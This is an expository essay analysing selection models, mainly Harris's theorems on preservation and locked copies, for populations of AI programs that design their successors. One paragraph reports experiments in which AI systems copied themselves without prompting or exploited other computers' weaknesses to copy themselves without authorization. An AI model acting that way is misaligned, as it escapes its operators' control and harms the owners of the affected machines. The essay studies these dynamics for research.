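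If one group of programs grows by 10% per generation in the long run and the rest grow by 5%, the ratio between them grows by nearly 5% per generation and the first group takes over. Harris's takeover criterion generalizes this argument. It also applies to groups defined by a trait, provided that the count of programs with the trait includes those whose parents did not have it.

Under the extinction criterion, a group's share of the population goes to zero if its long-run growth factor is below the root's lineage exponent, because the whole population outgrows it. So when all lineage exponents exist, only programs with the same lineage exponent as the root can have descendants that keep a share of the population.

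However, a line can keep the root's exponent and still die out. Suppose one line's fitness is always 1 and another's is t/(t+1) in generation t. Both have exponent 1, and the first line stays the same size. But by generation t the second has shrunk to 1/t of its original size, so it dies out even though its fitness approaches that of the first.

A lineage exponent can also fail to exist. Harris's example is a line whose fitness is 1 for a while, then 2 for much longer, then 1 for much longer still, and so on. If the periods last 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 generations, each one outweighs everything before it. Let this line compete with one whose fitness is always 1.5, starting with one program each:

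| Generation | Geometric average of the alternating line | Its share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.59 | 58% |
| 22 | 1.13 | 0.2% |
| 278 | 1.91 | almost 100% |
| 65,814 | 1.003 | almost 0% |

Neither line ever takes over. For such cases, Harris defines an upper exponent, the highest level to which the running average keeps returning, and a lower exponent, the lowest such level. In this example, the upper exponent is 2 and the lower is 1. A group is certain to take over if its lower exponent exceeds the other group's upper exponent. If only its upper exponent exceeds that level, its share repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 100%, but the other group may keep recovering.

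Real AI systems will not evolve for 65,814 generations on the same test. But the example shows that a line of programs can make up almost the whole population at one time and almost none of it later, with no change in the rules and no bad luck.

### A line with high fitness that dies out

Harris calculates all the exponents for one tree with many branches. The root has fitness 1. Each program has two possible successors, which it writes with equal probability, one better than itself and one worse by the same amount. This amount is 1/2 in the first generation and halves with each generation after that. A program's label lists the steps from the root, with 1 for a step to the better successor and 0 for a step to the worse one. Program 110, for instance, has fitness 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 = 1.625.

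Always taking the better branch gives fitness 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. These values approach 2 but never reach it, so f* is 2. A program in generation t can gain at most 1/2^t from all later improvements combined, and its lineage exponent is its fitness plus this amount.

The exponent is this high, even though half of all successors are worse than their parents, because later steps matter less and less. After enough good steps in a row, a program's descendants have fitness close to the best possible whatever happens next. Only a small fraction of programs take all those good steps, but that reduces the size of the line by a constant factor and doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

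In the third generation, 110 is the second fittest of eight programs, with a fitness of 1.625 against a mean of 1.45, and its line makes up 26% of the population. The line's share rises to about 31% by the sixth generation. It falls from the seventh generation on, eventually by about one eighth per generation, because the line's exponent is 1.625 + 0.125 = 1.75, while the root's is 2.

Program 110 took one bad step, and none of its descendants can make up for it because the remaining improvements are too small. The same is true of every program with a 0 in its history. In the long run, nearly all living programs descend from the program in any given generation that had taken only good steps.

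In this tree, mean fitness never falls and converges to 2, because each program's two successors are on average exactly as fit as their parent, which makes the transmission term zero. That equality is not guaranteed when programs design their successors.

### The preservation condition

Harris's preservation condition is enough to rule out a lasting decline in fitness. It requires every program that reproduces to have probability at least η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. Each program can meet this condition by proposing an exact copy of itself with probability η, provided the copy receives the same score as its parent.

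If f* is finite, the long-run geometric average of mean fitness is then at least η × f*. The proof has three steps.

1. Start with a program n. Among its descendants, count only those reached by steps in which the successor was at least as fit as its parent. Every program in this count has fitness at least fₙ, and at least a fraction η of its offspring also count. The counted group therefore grows by a factor of at least η × fₙ per generation, and so does the whole line in the long run.
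2. The root's exponent is at least as high as that of any descendant, so it is at least η × fₙ for every reachable program n.
3. Some reachable programs have fitness as close to f* as one likes, so the root's exponent is at least η × f*. By the growth identity, the root's exponent is the long-run geometric average of mean fitness.

If the exponent does not exist, the same argument gives the floor for the lower exponent.

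The proof holds even if the program with the best fitness is rare and all but a fraction η of its successors are poor. A program that appears once in a billion attempts gives the same floor as one that appears every time, although the population may take far longer to reach it.

If people reserve 20% of each program's offspring for exact copies, the floor is only 20% of f*. Reserving more raises the percentage but leaves less room for new designs. At 100%, the floor equals f*, but f* is just the fitness of the starting program because the line never produces a different program. A high η is most valuable when programs can reliably write new designs at least as good as themselves.

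### A population that never settles

The preservation condition does not guarantee that mean fitness converges. Harris proves this with an example in which f* is 1 and a main line of programs with fitness 1 continues forever. With η = 0.5, half of each main program's offspring continue the main line, and the other half are side programs.

Main programs write side programs with fitness 0.5 in odd generations and fitness 0 in even generations. Side programs with fitness 0.5 also reproduce, and half of their offspring have fitness 0.5 while the rest have fitness 0. So every program that reproduces has a 50% chance of writing a successor as fit as itself.

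From a single starting program, the population approaches a cycle. We can check the cycle by starting with 200 programs in the right proportions:

| Generation | Fitness 1 | Fitness 0.5 | Fitness 0 | Total | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 60 | 40 | 100 | 200 | 0.40 |
| Even | 30 | 40 | 10 | 80 | 0.625 |
| Odd | 15 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 0.40 |

In the first row, the 60 main programs leave 60 offspring: 30 main programs and 30 side programs with fitness 0.5. The 40 side programs leave 20 offspring, 10 with fitness 0.5 and 10 with fitness 0. This gives the second row, and the same calculation with worthless new side programs gives the third. The proportions are now the same as at the start.

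Mean fitness alternates between 0.40 and 0.625 forever. Its geometric average is √(0.40 × 0.625) = 0.5, which is exactly η × f*, so no higher floor is possible for these values. Even though the floor holds, a large part of the population can have fitness 0 at regular intervals, and here that share swings between 50% and 12.5%.

The total shrinks only because of the units of fitness. Doubling every fitness value would make the total alternate between 200 and 160 without changing the proportions.

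The main line has the highest possible fitness but cannot take over, because half of its offspring in every generation are side programs. Its share never goes above 37.5%. A line of exact copies with fitness 1 would grow twice as fast as this population, which is why Harris's stronger result requires locked copies.

### Omissions that could reverse a result

Harris notes that programs in the model do not communicate, form coalitions or respond strategically to one another, and that they cannot adapt their designs to the current population or to how people behave. Each program has a single parent, so the model excludes merging code from different lines. Some of these omissions affect only the details, but others could overturn the theorems.

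Strategic interaction between programs is the most serious problem. The proof of the floor assumes that a program as well designed as its parent also does as well as its parent, which is false when fitness is frequency-dependent. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, every program copied itself exactly, so η was 1 as a measure of design, yet mean fitness fell to a third of what a population of cooperators would have had. The same problem arises when people allocate computing resources by ranking programs against each other, because a copy's rank falls as its competitors improve.

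The results about extinction may not hold if programs can communicate or share code. In the binary tree, the line of program 110 dies out because it can never recover from its bad step. If it could take a better design from a competing line, its descendants could catch up, and the exponent calculated for the line alone would no longer predict whether it dies out. Its code could also survive in another line's programs after its own line had died out. These possibilities are realistic: *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might develop beyond human level, identifies data and cooperation among specialized agents, alongside better code and designs, as routes to recursive improvement. A tree in which each program has a single parent leaves out much of what happens when programs improve through data or cooperation.

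The model tracks averages, but a finite population with high average fitness can still die out by chance. Suppose that a machine runs only ten programs at a time, drawn at random in the proportions of the oscillating example. The draw contains no program from the main line in about 3% of odd generations and 1% of even ones. After that, the main line cannot return. The best remaining fitness is 0.5, and mean fitness falls to about 0.25, half of the supposed floor. Eventually, a draw will contain only programs with fitness 0, and the population will die out. With 100 programs, the main line would almost never disappear this way, but the number of leading AI systems may be closer to ten.

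A large population doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because many copies of one program may all make the same choice. Lo and Zhao allow for this in one version of their model of humans and AI, where all instances of an AI line take the same action in each generation, so the line no longer spreads its risk. Something similar could happen when programs design their successors. Suppose each program has a 90% chance of writing an equally good successor and a 10% chance of writing a worthless one. If a million programs write their successors independently, about 900,000 of the successors are good. If they all run the same code with the same random numbers, either all the successors are good or none are. The expected number of good successors is the same in both cases, but in the second the line has only a 0.5% chance of surviving for 50 generations. Harris's floor therefore requires programs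 to make their design choices at least partly independently.

The theorems can apply even when people do not choose the programs' fitness, f, as long as each program has a fixed fitness and fixed design probabilities. Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to copy themselves without authorization. If such programs spread on their own, f measures their success at spreading, which people may not want.

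## Locked copies when reachable fitness is bounded

A faithful copy is as likely as its parent to write bad successors, which is why the population in the oscillating example never settled. Harris's locking condition removes this risk for some copies. A locked copy has its parent's fitness, and all its descendants are identical to it. The condition requires every program to have probability at least η of producing a locked copy of itself.

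The people who run the machine can arrange this without help from the programs. For example, they can reserve 10% of each program's offspring for copies of its own code, and from then on rerun that code and ignore any new designs it proposes. The reserved fraction η may be tiny, but it must be above zero and the same for all programs.

Harris proves that if the condition holds and f* is finite and positive, mean fitness converges to f* and the population concentrates at that fitness. This is the strongest of the four possible meanings of "selection leads to high fitness".

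### The proof

If f* = 100 and η = 0.1, the threshold a can be 95, which is just below f* and, as required, above (1 − η) × f* = 90.

1. Call every locked program with fitness above 95 a top program. Top programs only produce copies of themselves, so all their offspring are top programs too.
2. Some reachable program has fitness above 95, since otherwise f* would be at most 95. Suppose its fitness is 98. At least a tenth of its offspring are locked copies, and their line grows by a factor of 98 per generation from then on.
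3. Every other program leaves at most 95 offspring outside the top group. If its fitness is 95 or less, it has no more than 95 offspring in total. If it is an unlocked program with fitness above 95, it may have up to 100, but at least a tenth of them are top programs, which leaves at most 90 others.
4. The top group therefore contains a line that grows by a factor of 98, while everything else grows by a factor of at most 95. The ratio between them rises by at least 3% per generation in the long run, so the top group's share of the population approaches 100%.
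5. Mean fitness eventually stays above any number less than 95. The same argument works for thresholds of 99, 99.9 and so on, and the mean can never exceed 100, so it converges to 100.

Concentration then follows, as it always does when f* is finite. The share of programs whose fitness is at least ε below f* is at most (f* − mean fitness)/ε. For example, if f* is 100 and the mean is 99.9, at most 10% of the programs can have fitness 99 or less.

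The third step implies that unlocked programs can shrink to a vanishing share of the population even when nothing is wrong with them. Suppose one line consists of perfect designers, which all have fitness 100 and never write a bad successor. If a tenth of their offspring are locked in every generation, the number of unlocked programs in the line grows by a factor of only 90 per generation, while the number of locked copies grows by a factor of 100.

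### What locking adds to faithful copying

Suppose that 70% of the offspring of every program with fitness 2 have fitness 0, and the other 30% are faithful copies. If the population starts with only programs of fitness 2, its mean fitness is 2 at first and 0.6 in every later generation. The preservation condition holds with η = 0.3, and the floor is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, exactly the mean in those later generations.

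Now lock a third of the copies. The offspring of an unlocked program are then 70% worthless, 20% unlocked copies and 10% locked copies. Starting with 10,000 unlocked programs gives:

| Generation | Unlocked, fitness 2 | Locked, fitness 2 | Fitness 0 | Unlocked part of the mean | Locked part of the mean | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 14,000 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
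| 2 | 1,600 | 4,800 | 5,600 | 0.267 | 0.800 | 1.067 |
| 3 | 640 | 9,920 | 2,240 | 0.100 | 1.550 | 1.650 |
| 4 | 256 | 19,968 | 896 | 0.024 | 1.891 | 1.915 |

The mean fitness tends to 2. In the first generation after the start it is 0.6, the same as without locking, because a locked copy is no fitter than an unlocked one. Locking makes a difference one generation later, when the locked copies leave no worthless offspring.

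The two columns before the last one divide the mean into the contributions of locked and unlocked programs. Each contribution is 2 times the group's share of the population. The unlocked contribution shrinks toward zero, so the locked contribution approaches the whole mean.

This happens whenever the theorem applies. The top programs in the proof are all locked, and their share approaches 100%, so the share of unlocked programs approaches zero. Unlocked programs can't have fitness above f*, so their contribution to the mean also approaches zero. By the time the population reaches the high mean fitness that the theorem guarantees, almost nothing in it changes any more.

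A much smaller η only delays the outcome. Suppose one offspring in a million is a locked copy and the rest of the 30% are unlocked copies. The ratio of locked programs to all others more than triples in each generation, so locked programs still make up more than half of the population by the thirteenth. The takeover is this fast because so many offspring are worthless. If unlocked programs designed better successors, locked ones would have a smaller advantage and would need longer to take over, but mean fitness would be higher in the meantime.

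### Kingman's model: copies that can always mutate again

Kingman (1978), in *A simple model for the balance between selection and mutation*, studied a population in which no copy is ever locked. In each generation, a fraction β of the programs are mutants. The rest are exact copies, and parents leave copies in proportion to their fitness. A mutant's fitness has nothing to do with its parent's but comes from a fixed distribution, as if mutation had knocked down a house of cards. If the highest possible fitness is 1, then

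new share with fitness x = (1 − β) × old share with fitness x × x ÷ mean fitness + β × share of mutants with fitness x

Apart from new mutants, the share of programs with fitness very close to 1 changes by a factor of (1 − β)/mean fitness each generation. This share grows if mean fitness is below 1 − β and shrinks if it is above. So if a lasting cluster of programs forms near fitness 1, mean fitness must settle at 1 − β.

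A cluster forms if mutants and their copies don't fill the whole population at lower levels of fitness. When the mean is 1 − β, the share of programs with fitness x is multiplied by x in each generation, if we leave out new mutants. One mutant and its copies therefore take up 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x) places over time. The condition for a cluster is

β × average of 1/(1 − x) over all mutants < 1

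The left side is the share of the population below the top, and the cluster is what remains.

Suppose the fraction of mutants within a distance h of the top is h², so that one mutant in a hundred has fitness above 0.9. The average mutant has fitness 1/3, and the average of 1/(1 − x) is 2. A cluster then forms if fewer than half of the offspring are mutants:

| Mutation rate β | Share in the cluster at the top | Final mean fitness |
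|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 0.90 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0% | 0.44 |

At a mutation rate of 10%, 20% of the programs are outside the cluster. Their fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5, so the mean fitness of the whole population is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

The same result holds in general. *Emergence of condensation in Kingman's model of selection and mutation* (Dereich and Mörters, 2012) gives the limiting distribution, whose mean works out to 1 − β whenever there is a cluster. *Another path to Kingman model for the balance between mutation and selection* (Hénard, 2024) gives a new proof that also covers starting populations with programs fitter than any mutant. If a cluster forms, the mean converges to (1 − β) times the best fitness among the initial programs and the mutants. If none forms, the mean is at least that high. In the last row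 of the table, for example, it is 0.44 rather than 0.40.

In Kingman's model, every program has probability 1 − β of leaving an exact copy, so η in the preservation condition is 1 − β. When there is a cluster, mean fitness settles exactly at that condition's floor, η × f*. The error threshold is a special case of the model. If all mutants have the same fitness s and the best initial program has fitness 1, the condition for a cluster becomes 1 − β > s. If the best program is five times as fit as its mutants and has a 37% chance of being copied perfectly, the cluster holds 21% of the population, as in the earlier calculation for Eigen's model.

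Hénard's proof compares each population with one that consists entirely of the best programs. The mean fitness of that population never rises. With the mutants from the example and a mutation rate of 10%, it falls from 1 to 0.93, then to 0.92, and approaches 0.90. Any other population with the same best fitness has a mean no higher than this population's in every generation. If a population starts with only worthless programs, its mean rises through 0.03, 0.48 and 0.57 toward 0.90.

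The cluster can form even if no program ever has fitness 1. Dereich and Mörters calculate that after n generations, the fitness of its members is typically below 1 by an amount proportional to 1/n. Programs that fall short by much more than that have been outgrown by fitter ones over the n generations. In the example, the average gap is about 2/n, which is 0.02 after 100 generations and 0.002 after 1,000.

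So selection reaches the maximum fitness in Kingman's model, but mutation keeps the population's mean below it. Locking removes this loss. If 10% of all offspring are mutants, 80% are unlocked copies and 10% are locked copies, the argument from Harris's proof applies and the mean fitness tends to 1 instead of 0.9. Mutants still arise, but only from a shrinking group of unlocked parents.

### Locks that are not quite secure

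Harris leaves open how much of the theorem still holds if the locking condition is weaker. The argument behind the preservation floor partly answers this. Suppose each copy in a supposedly locked line has a small probability δ of writing something else. A line with fitness f then grows by a factor of at least (1 − δ) × f per generation, so the long-run geometric average of mean fitness is at least (1 − δ) × f*.

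This floor doesn't depend on the size of η. Even if programs very rarely start nearly locked lines, the long-run loss depends only on how often the locks fail. In the example with fitness 2, if a lock fails 1% of the time and the results are always worthless, the final mean is 1.98.

Because mean fitness can never exceed f*, a geometric average this high means that it is rarely far below f*. With δ = 0.01, it can be below half of f* in at most about 1.5% of generations in the long run. But mean fitness may keep fluctuating, so it need not converge as it does in the theorem.

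Even a program that copies itself perfectly can stop counting as locked, because an exact copy may have a different fitness from its parent if people revise the benchmark or if fitness is frequency-dependent.

### The best reachable program may be a poor one

Locked lines never improve, so if a population reaches high fitness, unlocked programs must have designed the high-fitness programs first. The theorem implies that the population will end up near the best fitness unlocked programs can reach, but it does not imply that they are good at designing high-fitness programs.

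Mean fitness fell to zero in the chain of programs with fitness 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Suppose each program now makes 10% of its offspring locked copies of itself and uses the rest to continue the chain. Mean fitness drops from 1 to 0.55 and then to 0.47. It then rises to 0.57, 0.78 and 0.92 and approaches 1, as locked copies of the starting program take over. Locking prevents the fall to zero, and the theorem holds. But the population ends up no fitter than it began, because the starting program was the fittest in the chain and so f* is 1.

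A different starting program might have led to programs with fitness 100, but f* leaves these out. It also leaves out a high-fitness program if the only route to it passes through a program that crashes before writing a successor.

People can reduce this problem by starting several lines from different programs. If all the lines satisfy the locking condition and receive resources according to the same fixed score, the whole population converges to the highest f* among them. But there may still be much better programs that none of the lines leads to.

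### How long convergence takes

The theorem does not give the speed at which mean fitness approaches f*. In the example with fitness 2, the mean nearly reached f* in four generations because the best program was present from the start.

Harris gives another example in which no program attains f*. The programs form a sequence with fitness 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, beginning with the starting program. A fraction η of each program's offspring are locked copies, and the rest are the next program in the sequence. Mean fitness converges to f*, which is 1 here. With η = 0.1, it is about 0.97 in the hundredth generation and about 0.997 in the ten-thousandth. The distance from f* is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of generations, so getting ten times closer takes about a hundred times as many generations.

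The slow pace comes from competition between locked lines. Better programs appear later, and there are fewer of them because only 90% of each unlocked program's offspring move on to the next stage. The locked lines descended from these better programs start late and small, and have to overtake older lines that are almost as fit. Each locked line is eventually overtaken by a later one and dies out, although locked programs as a group approach 100% of the population.

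Convergence takes longer still if fitness has to fall before it can rise. Suppose the only route to a program with fitness 2 leads through 20 generations of programs with fitness 0.1. A line that takes this route shrinks by a factor of 10²⁰. If it then doubles every generation, it needs about 66 more generations to regain its original size. This is only a delay in the mathematics, but on an actual machine a line that shrinks this much dies out.

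### When the search stops

In the model, unlocked programs keep searching however small their share of the population becomes. In a finite population, their share can reach zero, and after that no better program will be found.

Suppose a machine has room for 10,000 programs and starts with the same unlocked programs as in the table. Suppose also that one in a million of their successors has fitness 3 and leaves the same proportions of worthless, unlocked and locked offspring. According to the equations, programs with fitness 3 make up half of the population after about 35 generations and then take over.

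The machine will probably never run a program with fitness 3. The expected number of unlocked programs falls from 10,000 to 2,000, 1,333, 500 and 121, and by the eighth generation there are probably none left. Before they disappear, they write about 20,000 successors, half of them in the first generation. The chance that one of these has fitness 3 is about 2%. In the other 98% of cases, mean fitness settles permanently at 2. The equations give a different answer because they include two hundredths of a program in the first generation, and this fraction then multiplies.

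A line of programs that keeps searching through mutation can disappear quickly. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in Avida, a software platform on which short programs copy themselves and compete for space. Populations of 3,600 programs first evolved for about 15,000 generations, each at a fixed mutation rate. A rate of about 4.6 mutations per program per generation led to the highest final fitness. Programs with this rate then competed against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The programs without mutation drove the others extinct in all 50 runs, each time in fewer than 40 generations.

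The programs without mutation were in effect a locked line. They won because they had no harmful mutations, and once they had won, no further improvement was possible.

Searching programs can win if they find an improvement soon enough. Clune and colleagues also ran contests in a much simpler setting, where fitness depended only on how often one instruction occurred in the program. The best mutation rate there was 0.24 per program per generation. Programs with this rate took over in 238 of 250 contests, and programs without mutation took over in two. When one of the searching programs had the improvement from the start, the searching side won 249 times and the side without mutation never won. The mutation rate was also lower than in the first setting, which meant fewer harmful mutations, so waiting time is not the only reason the results differed.

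Biologists know of a more general tendency toward fewer mutations. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* describes the reduction principle, a result by Feldman, Liberman and colleagues about large, randomly mating populations in a constant environment. At equilibrium, the lowest possible mutation rate, typically zero, is the only one that no competitor with a different rate can invade. The result is restricted to equilibrium because a population that can still improve can benefit from mutation, although selection may remove the mutations before the improvement arrives.

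A search can get stuck even if it runs forever. *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence* (Rudolph, 2001) analyzes a search that keeps one candidate solution and replaces it only when a mutation improves on it. After each failure, the search makes its mutations smaller. If a better solution lies some distance away, the chance of reaching it shrinks with every failed attempt. For example, if the chances are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, they add up to only 2%, so the search has at least a 98% chance of never reaching the better solution. In the machine with 10,000 programs, the chance per attempt stays the same but the number of attempts shrinks, with much the same effect.

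Rudolph suggests adding occasional mutations whose size does not shrink. The equivalent for self-designing programs is to reserve a fixed part of the machine for unlocked ones. If 100 of the 10,000 places always go to successors of unlocked programs, a design that comes up once in a million attempts takes about 10,000 generations to appear on average. Until then, mean fitness stays up to 1% below that of a fully locked population, which seems a small loss if there is a good chance that something better is reachable.

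## What changes when reachable fitness has no upper bound

Locked copies make a population concentrate near f* when f* is finite, but an infinite f* leaves no level to concentrate near. The closest equivalent is for the share of programs above any chosen fitness level to approach 100%. This can happen, but locked copies do not guarantee it.

### The mean exceeds every level

Harris showed that if the locking condition holds and reachable fitness is unbounded, mean fitness exceeds every level infinitely often. Suppose instead that mean fitness stayed at or below 1,000 from some generation on. The population would then grow by a factor of at most 1,000 per generation. But some reachable program has fitness 2,000, and under the locking condition it founds a locked line that grows by a factor of 2,000 per generation. That line would eventually outnumber the population that contains it, which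 is impossible. The same argument works for any other level.

The weaker preservation condition is enough for a similar result. Under it, the long-run geometric average is at least η × f for every reachable fitness f. When f has no upper bound, η × f has none either, so the geometric average goes to infinity and the population eventually outgrows every constant rate of growth. Neither result rules out bad generations along the way.

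### Most programs can still score zero

Harris's example has a main line of unlocked programs whose fitness rises very fast. Suppose 10% of each main program's offspring are locked copies, 1% are improved successors that continue the main line, and 89% are dead (fitness 0). Each improved successor is g times as fit as its parent.

Old locked lines keep growing, so the question is whether they outnumber what the main line has just produced. Compare a locked line that began j generations earlier with all the newest offspring of the main line. The ratio between them is

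0.1 × 100^j × g^(−j(j+1)/2)

The 0.1 is the share of offspring that were locked at the start. The main line passes on only one offspring in 100 per generation, which gives the locked line an advantage of 100^j. But main programs leave g times as many offspring as locked ones after one generation, g² times as many after two, and so on. Multiplying these factors of g together gives the power of g.

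Adding up the locked lines of all ages gives the proportions that the population settles into:

| Rise in fitness per generation (g) | Locked programs | Dead programs | Part of the mean that comes from improved successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | almost 100% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 10 | 71% | 29% | 32% |
| 100 | 18% | 81% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 89% | 99.9% |

At g = 10,000, the locked lines from one generation earlier amount to a thousandth of the newest offspring, and older ones are negligible. In every generation, nearly nine programs in ten are dead, while the mean rises ten-thousandfold. Harris attributes the high mean to the locked programs, which are as fit as the newest parents. With these numbers, though, almost all of the mean comes from the 1% of successors that are improved, and it would be about a thousand times lower without them.

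At g = 2, the locked lines far outnumber all other programs. The most numerous ones began six generations earlier, and they outnumber the newest offspring by nearly 48,000 to one. About 97% of all programs have a fitness between a fifth of the mean and roughly three times the mean. If fitness rises more slowly still, for example through 1, 2, 3, 4, ..., the ratio between successive fitness values approaches 1 and the share of dead programs approaches zero. Almost the whole population then eventually exceeds any fixed fitness level.

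So concentration fails when newcomers outgrow the accumulated copies, and the lack of an upper bound is not enough to cause this. The improvements don't have to be ten-thousandfold, because the main line can stay ahead with smaller ones if they are frequent. For example, if half of all offspring are improved successors, 10% are locked and 40% are dead, then about 34% of the population stays dead even if fitness only doubles in each generation.

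### The mean cannot return to low levels

Harris leaves open whether mean fitness can keep falling back to low levels between its peaks. It cannot if the mean is finite in every generation. The proof below, which is not in Harris's paper, uses the paper's growth identity, in which the population grows each generation by a factor equal to its mean fitness.

1. Choose an earlier generation u and set the size of its population to 1. Every program running then, with fitness f, leaves at least η × f locked copies of itself. (If it is already locked, all its offspring are locked copies.)
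2. These copies multiply by f in each later generation. By generation t there are at least η × f^(t−u) of them for each original program, and between them they leave at least η × f^(t−u+1) offspring.
3. The average of a power is at least as large as the same power of the average. Averaged over all the programs in generation u, these locked lines therefore leave at least η × ⟨f(u)⟩^(t−u+1) offspring.
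4. By generation t, the whole population has grown to the product of the mean fitnesses from u to t − 1. Mean fitness is the number of offspring divided by the number of programs, so

⟨f(t)⟩ ≥ η × ⟨f(u)⟩^(t−u+1) ÷ [⟨f(u)⟩ × ⟨f(u+1)⟩ × … × ⟨f(t−1)⟩]

5. Now let u be the generation with the highest mean before t. The divisor is a product of t − u means, none of them greater than ⟨f(u)⟩, so it is at most ⟨f(u)⟩^(t−u). This leaves

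⟨f(t)⟩ ≥ η × the highest earlier mean

If η is 0.1 and mean fitness has reached 1,000, it can never fall below 100 again. Since the highest earlier mean grows without limit when fitness is unbounded, the mean also goes to infinity.

The floor also holds when fitness is bounded, and no higher floor is possible in general. If a generation consists of unlocked programs with fitness 1,000, and nine tenths of their offspring are dead and the rest are locked copies, mean fitness drops to exactly 100.

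The result also limits how much of the population can stay at low fitness. For any fitness level L, parents with fitness L or less produce at most a fraction L/⟨f(t)⟩ of the next generation, and this fraction shrinks to zero as the mean rises. At least a fraction η of the remaining offspring are locked copies of their parents, so their fitness is also above L. In the long run, the share of programs above any chosen level is therefore at least about η, which is a tenth of the population with 10% locking. The example with g = 10,000 comes close to this minimum.

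The proof requires locking. With preservation alone, the line descended from a good program may lose a factor of η in every generation instead of only once, so the lower bound set by a past peak keeps falling with each generation. The mean is always finite if each program can write only finitely many different successors, but if a program can write infinitely many, rare successors with extremely high fitness can make the mean infinite, and population shares are then undefined.

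### What "unbounded" can mean on a finite machine

A machine with room for 10,000 programs cannot give any program more than 10,000 offspring. It can still run the example with g = 10,000, because multiplying all fitness values by the same number leaves population shares unchanged. Each generation has about 100 improved programs, 1,000 locked ones and 8,900 dead ones. The improved programs score so high that they receive nearly all the places, about 100 each. The same happens to their improved successors in each later generation, so scores rise without limit while each improved program still has only about 100 offspring.

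Rescaling fitness does not solve the problem. Dividing all scores in each generation by the highest one caps fitness at 1 without changing any program's share of the population, so 89% of the population is still dead. The convergence theorem does not apply because a locked copy no longer keeps its parent's fitness. Its rescaled fitness falls by a factor of 10,000 in each generation as better programs appear. Boundedness is therefore a useful assumption only if we measure fitness on a scale where an unchanged program keeps the same value. On such a scale, "unbounded" means that for any program and any factor, some later program can be fitter by that factor.

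Strictly speaking, fitness always has an upper bound on a finite machine with a fixed score, because a finite memory can hold only finitely many different programs, and one of them has the highest score. But the number of possible programs is so large that a population may stay far below the maximum for its whole existence. Until improvement slows down, the unbounded example describes a population better than the theorem about the limit does. Once improvement ends, convergence can be quick. Suppose that fitness stops rising in the example with g = 10,000, so that the unlocked 1% are only as fit as their parents from then on. The share of dead programs is still 89% one generation later, but it drops to 8% and then 0.09% in the next two generations.

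For AI agents, the limit may depend on which parts they can change. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) considers coding agents that rewrite their scaffold (the prompts, tools and code around an AI model) while the model itself stays frozen. In the paper's formal model, a new scaffold can make better results possible, but the frozen AI model ultimately limits their quality. Scores could therefore rise for a long time even though a ceiling exists. The paper identifies a fixed maximum of quality as the most difficult assumption, since a truly open-ended goal would not have one.

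On a small machine, chance can break the floor of η times the highest earlier mean, just as it can break the preservation floor. If a machine runs ten programs and each new one has a 10% chance of being locked, a generation has a 35% chance of containing no new locked copy. Operators can avoid this by reserving a place for a locked copy.

### Random improvement without a ceiling

Biologists and physicists have studied unbounded fitness in models where improvements come from random mutation. *Evolution in random fitness landscapes* (Park and Krug, 2007) removes the upper limit on fitness from Kingman's model, in which a mutant's fitness does not depend on its parent's. In the paper's main case, the fraction of mutants with fitness above w is e^(−w), so very fit mutants are possible but extremely rare.

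In an infinite population, mean fitness then grows in proportion to time. With a mutation rate of 10%, it is about 900 after 1,000 generations. About 90% of the programs have fitness near 1,000, give or take 32, while the other 10% are mostly new mutants with an average fitness of 1. The fitness gap between the two groups keeps growing. As in Harris's example, a fixed share of the population stays unfit while the mean rises forever, but here that share is only as large as the mutation rate.

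If very fit mutants are less rare, the equations break down. Suppose the fraction of mutants with fitness above w is (1 + w)^(−3). Their mean fitness is only 1/2, but in every generation selection multiplies the number of programs with fitness w by an amount proportional to w, which gives more and more weight to the fittest programs. By the third generation, the mean fitness is infinite. The proof of the floor has to exclude this case.

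Finite populations behave very differently. With 1,000 programs and a mutation rate of 1%, about ten mutants appear per generation. Park and Krug show that over long periods the mean roughly follows the fitness of the best mutant so far, which grows only like the logarithm of the number of mutants:

| Generations | Mean fitness in an infinite population | Average fitness of the best mutant so far, with 1,000 programs |
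|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 9.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 16.7 |

The infinite population is so far ahead because it always contains a tiny fraction of programs at every level of fitness, and selection can multiply them immediately. In a finite population, each of these programs must first appear, and may then die out. A single mutant that is 5% fitter than the rest has only about a 10% chance of taking over.

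Part of the slowdown comes from the assumption that a mutant's fitness doesn't depend on its parent's, which makes each new record harder to beat than the last. Park and Krug contrast this with models in which a mutation multiplies the parent's fitness by a random factor, so improvements don't become rarer in the same way. Programs that design their successors might resemble either model, depending on whether a better program is also a better starting point for the next improvement.

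*Explicit solutions for replicator-mutator equations* (Alfaro and Carles, 2014) models a population in which offspring differ in fitness from their parents by small random steps, equally likely to be up or down. Fitness is a growth rate in continuous time and has no upper bound. If the population starts with a single type at fitness 0, its mean fitness rises without limit, and nearly all of the population stays close to that mean. In the model's units, mean fitness at time t is t² and the variance is only 2t, so at time 100 the mean is 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 14.

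The result depends heavily on the starting population. If fitness initially follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/2, the mean becomes infinite at time 2, and the share of the population at every finite fitness level falls to zero. Alfaro and Carles call this extinction, though it means that fitness has become infinite, not that the population has stopped reproducing. If the initial distribution has a tail heavier than exponential, the equation has no solution at any time after the start. The sequel, *Replicator-mutator equations with quadratic fitness* (Alfaro and Carles, 2016), shows that if fitness is the square of a trait that mutates in small steps, the solution always breaks down in finite time.

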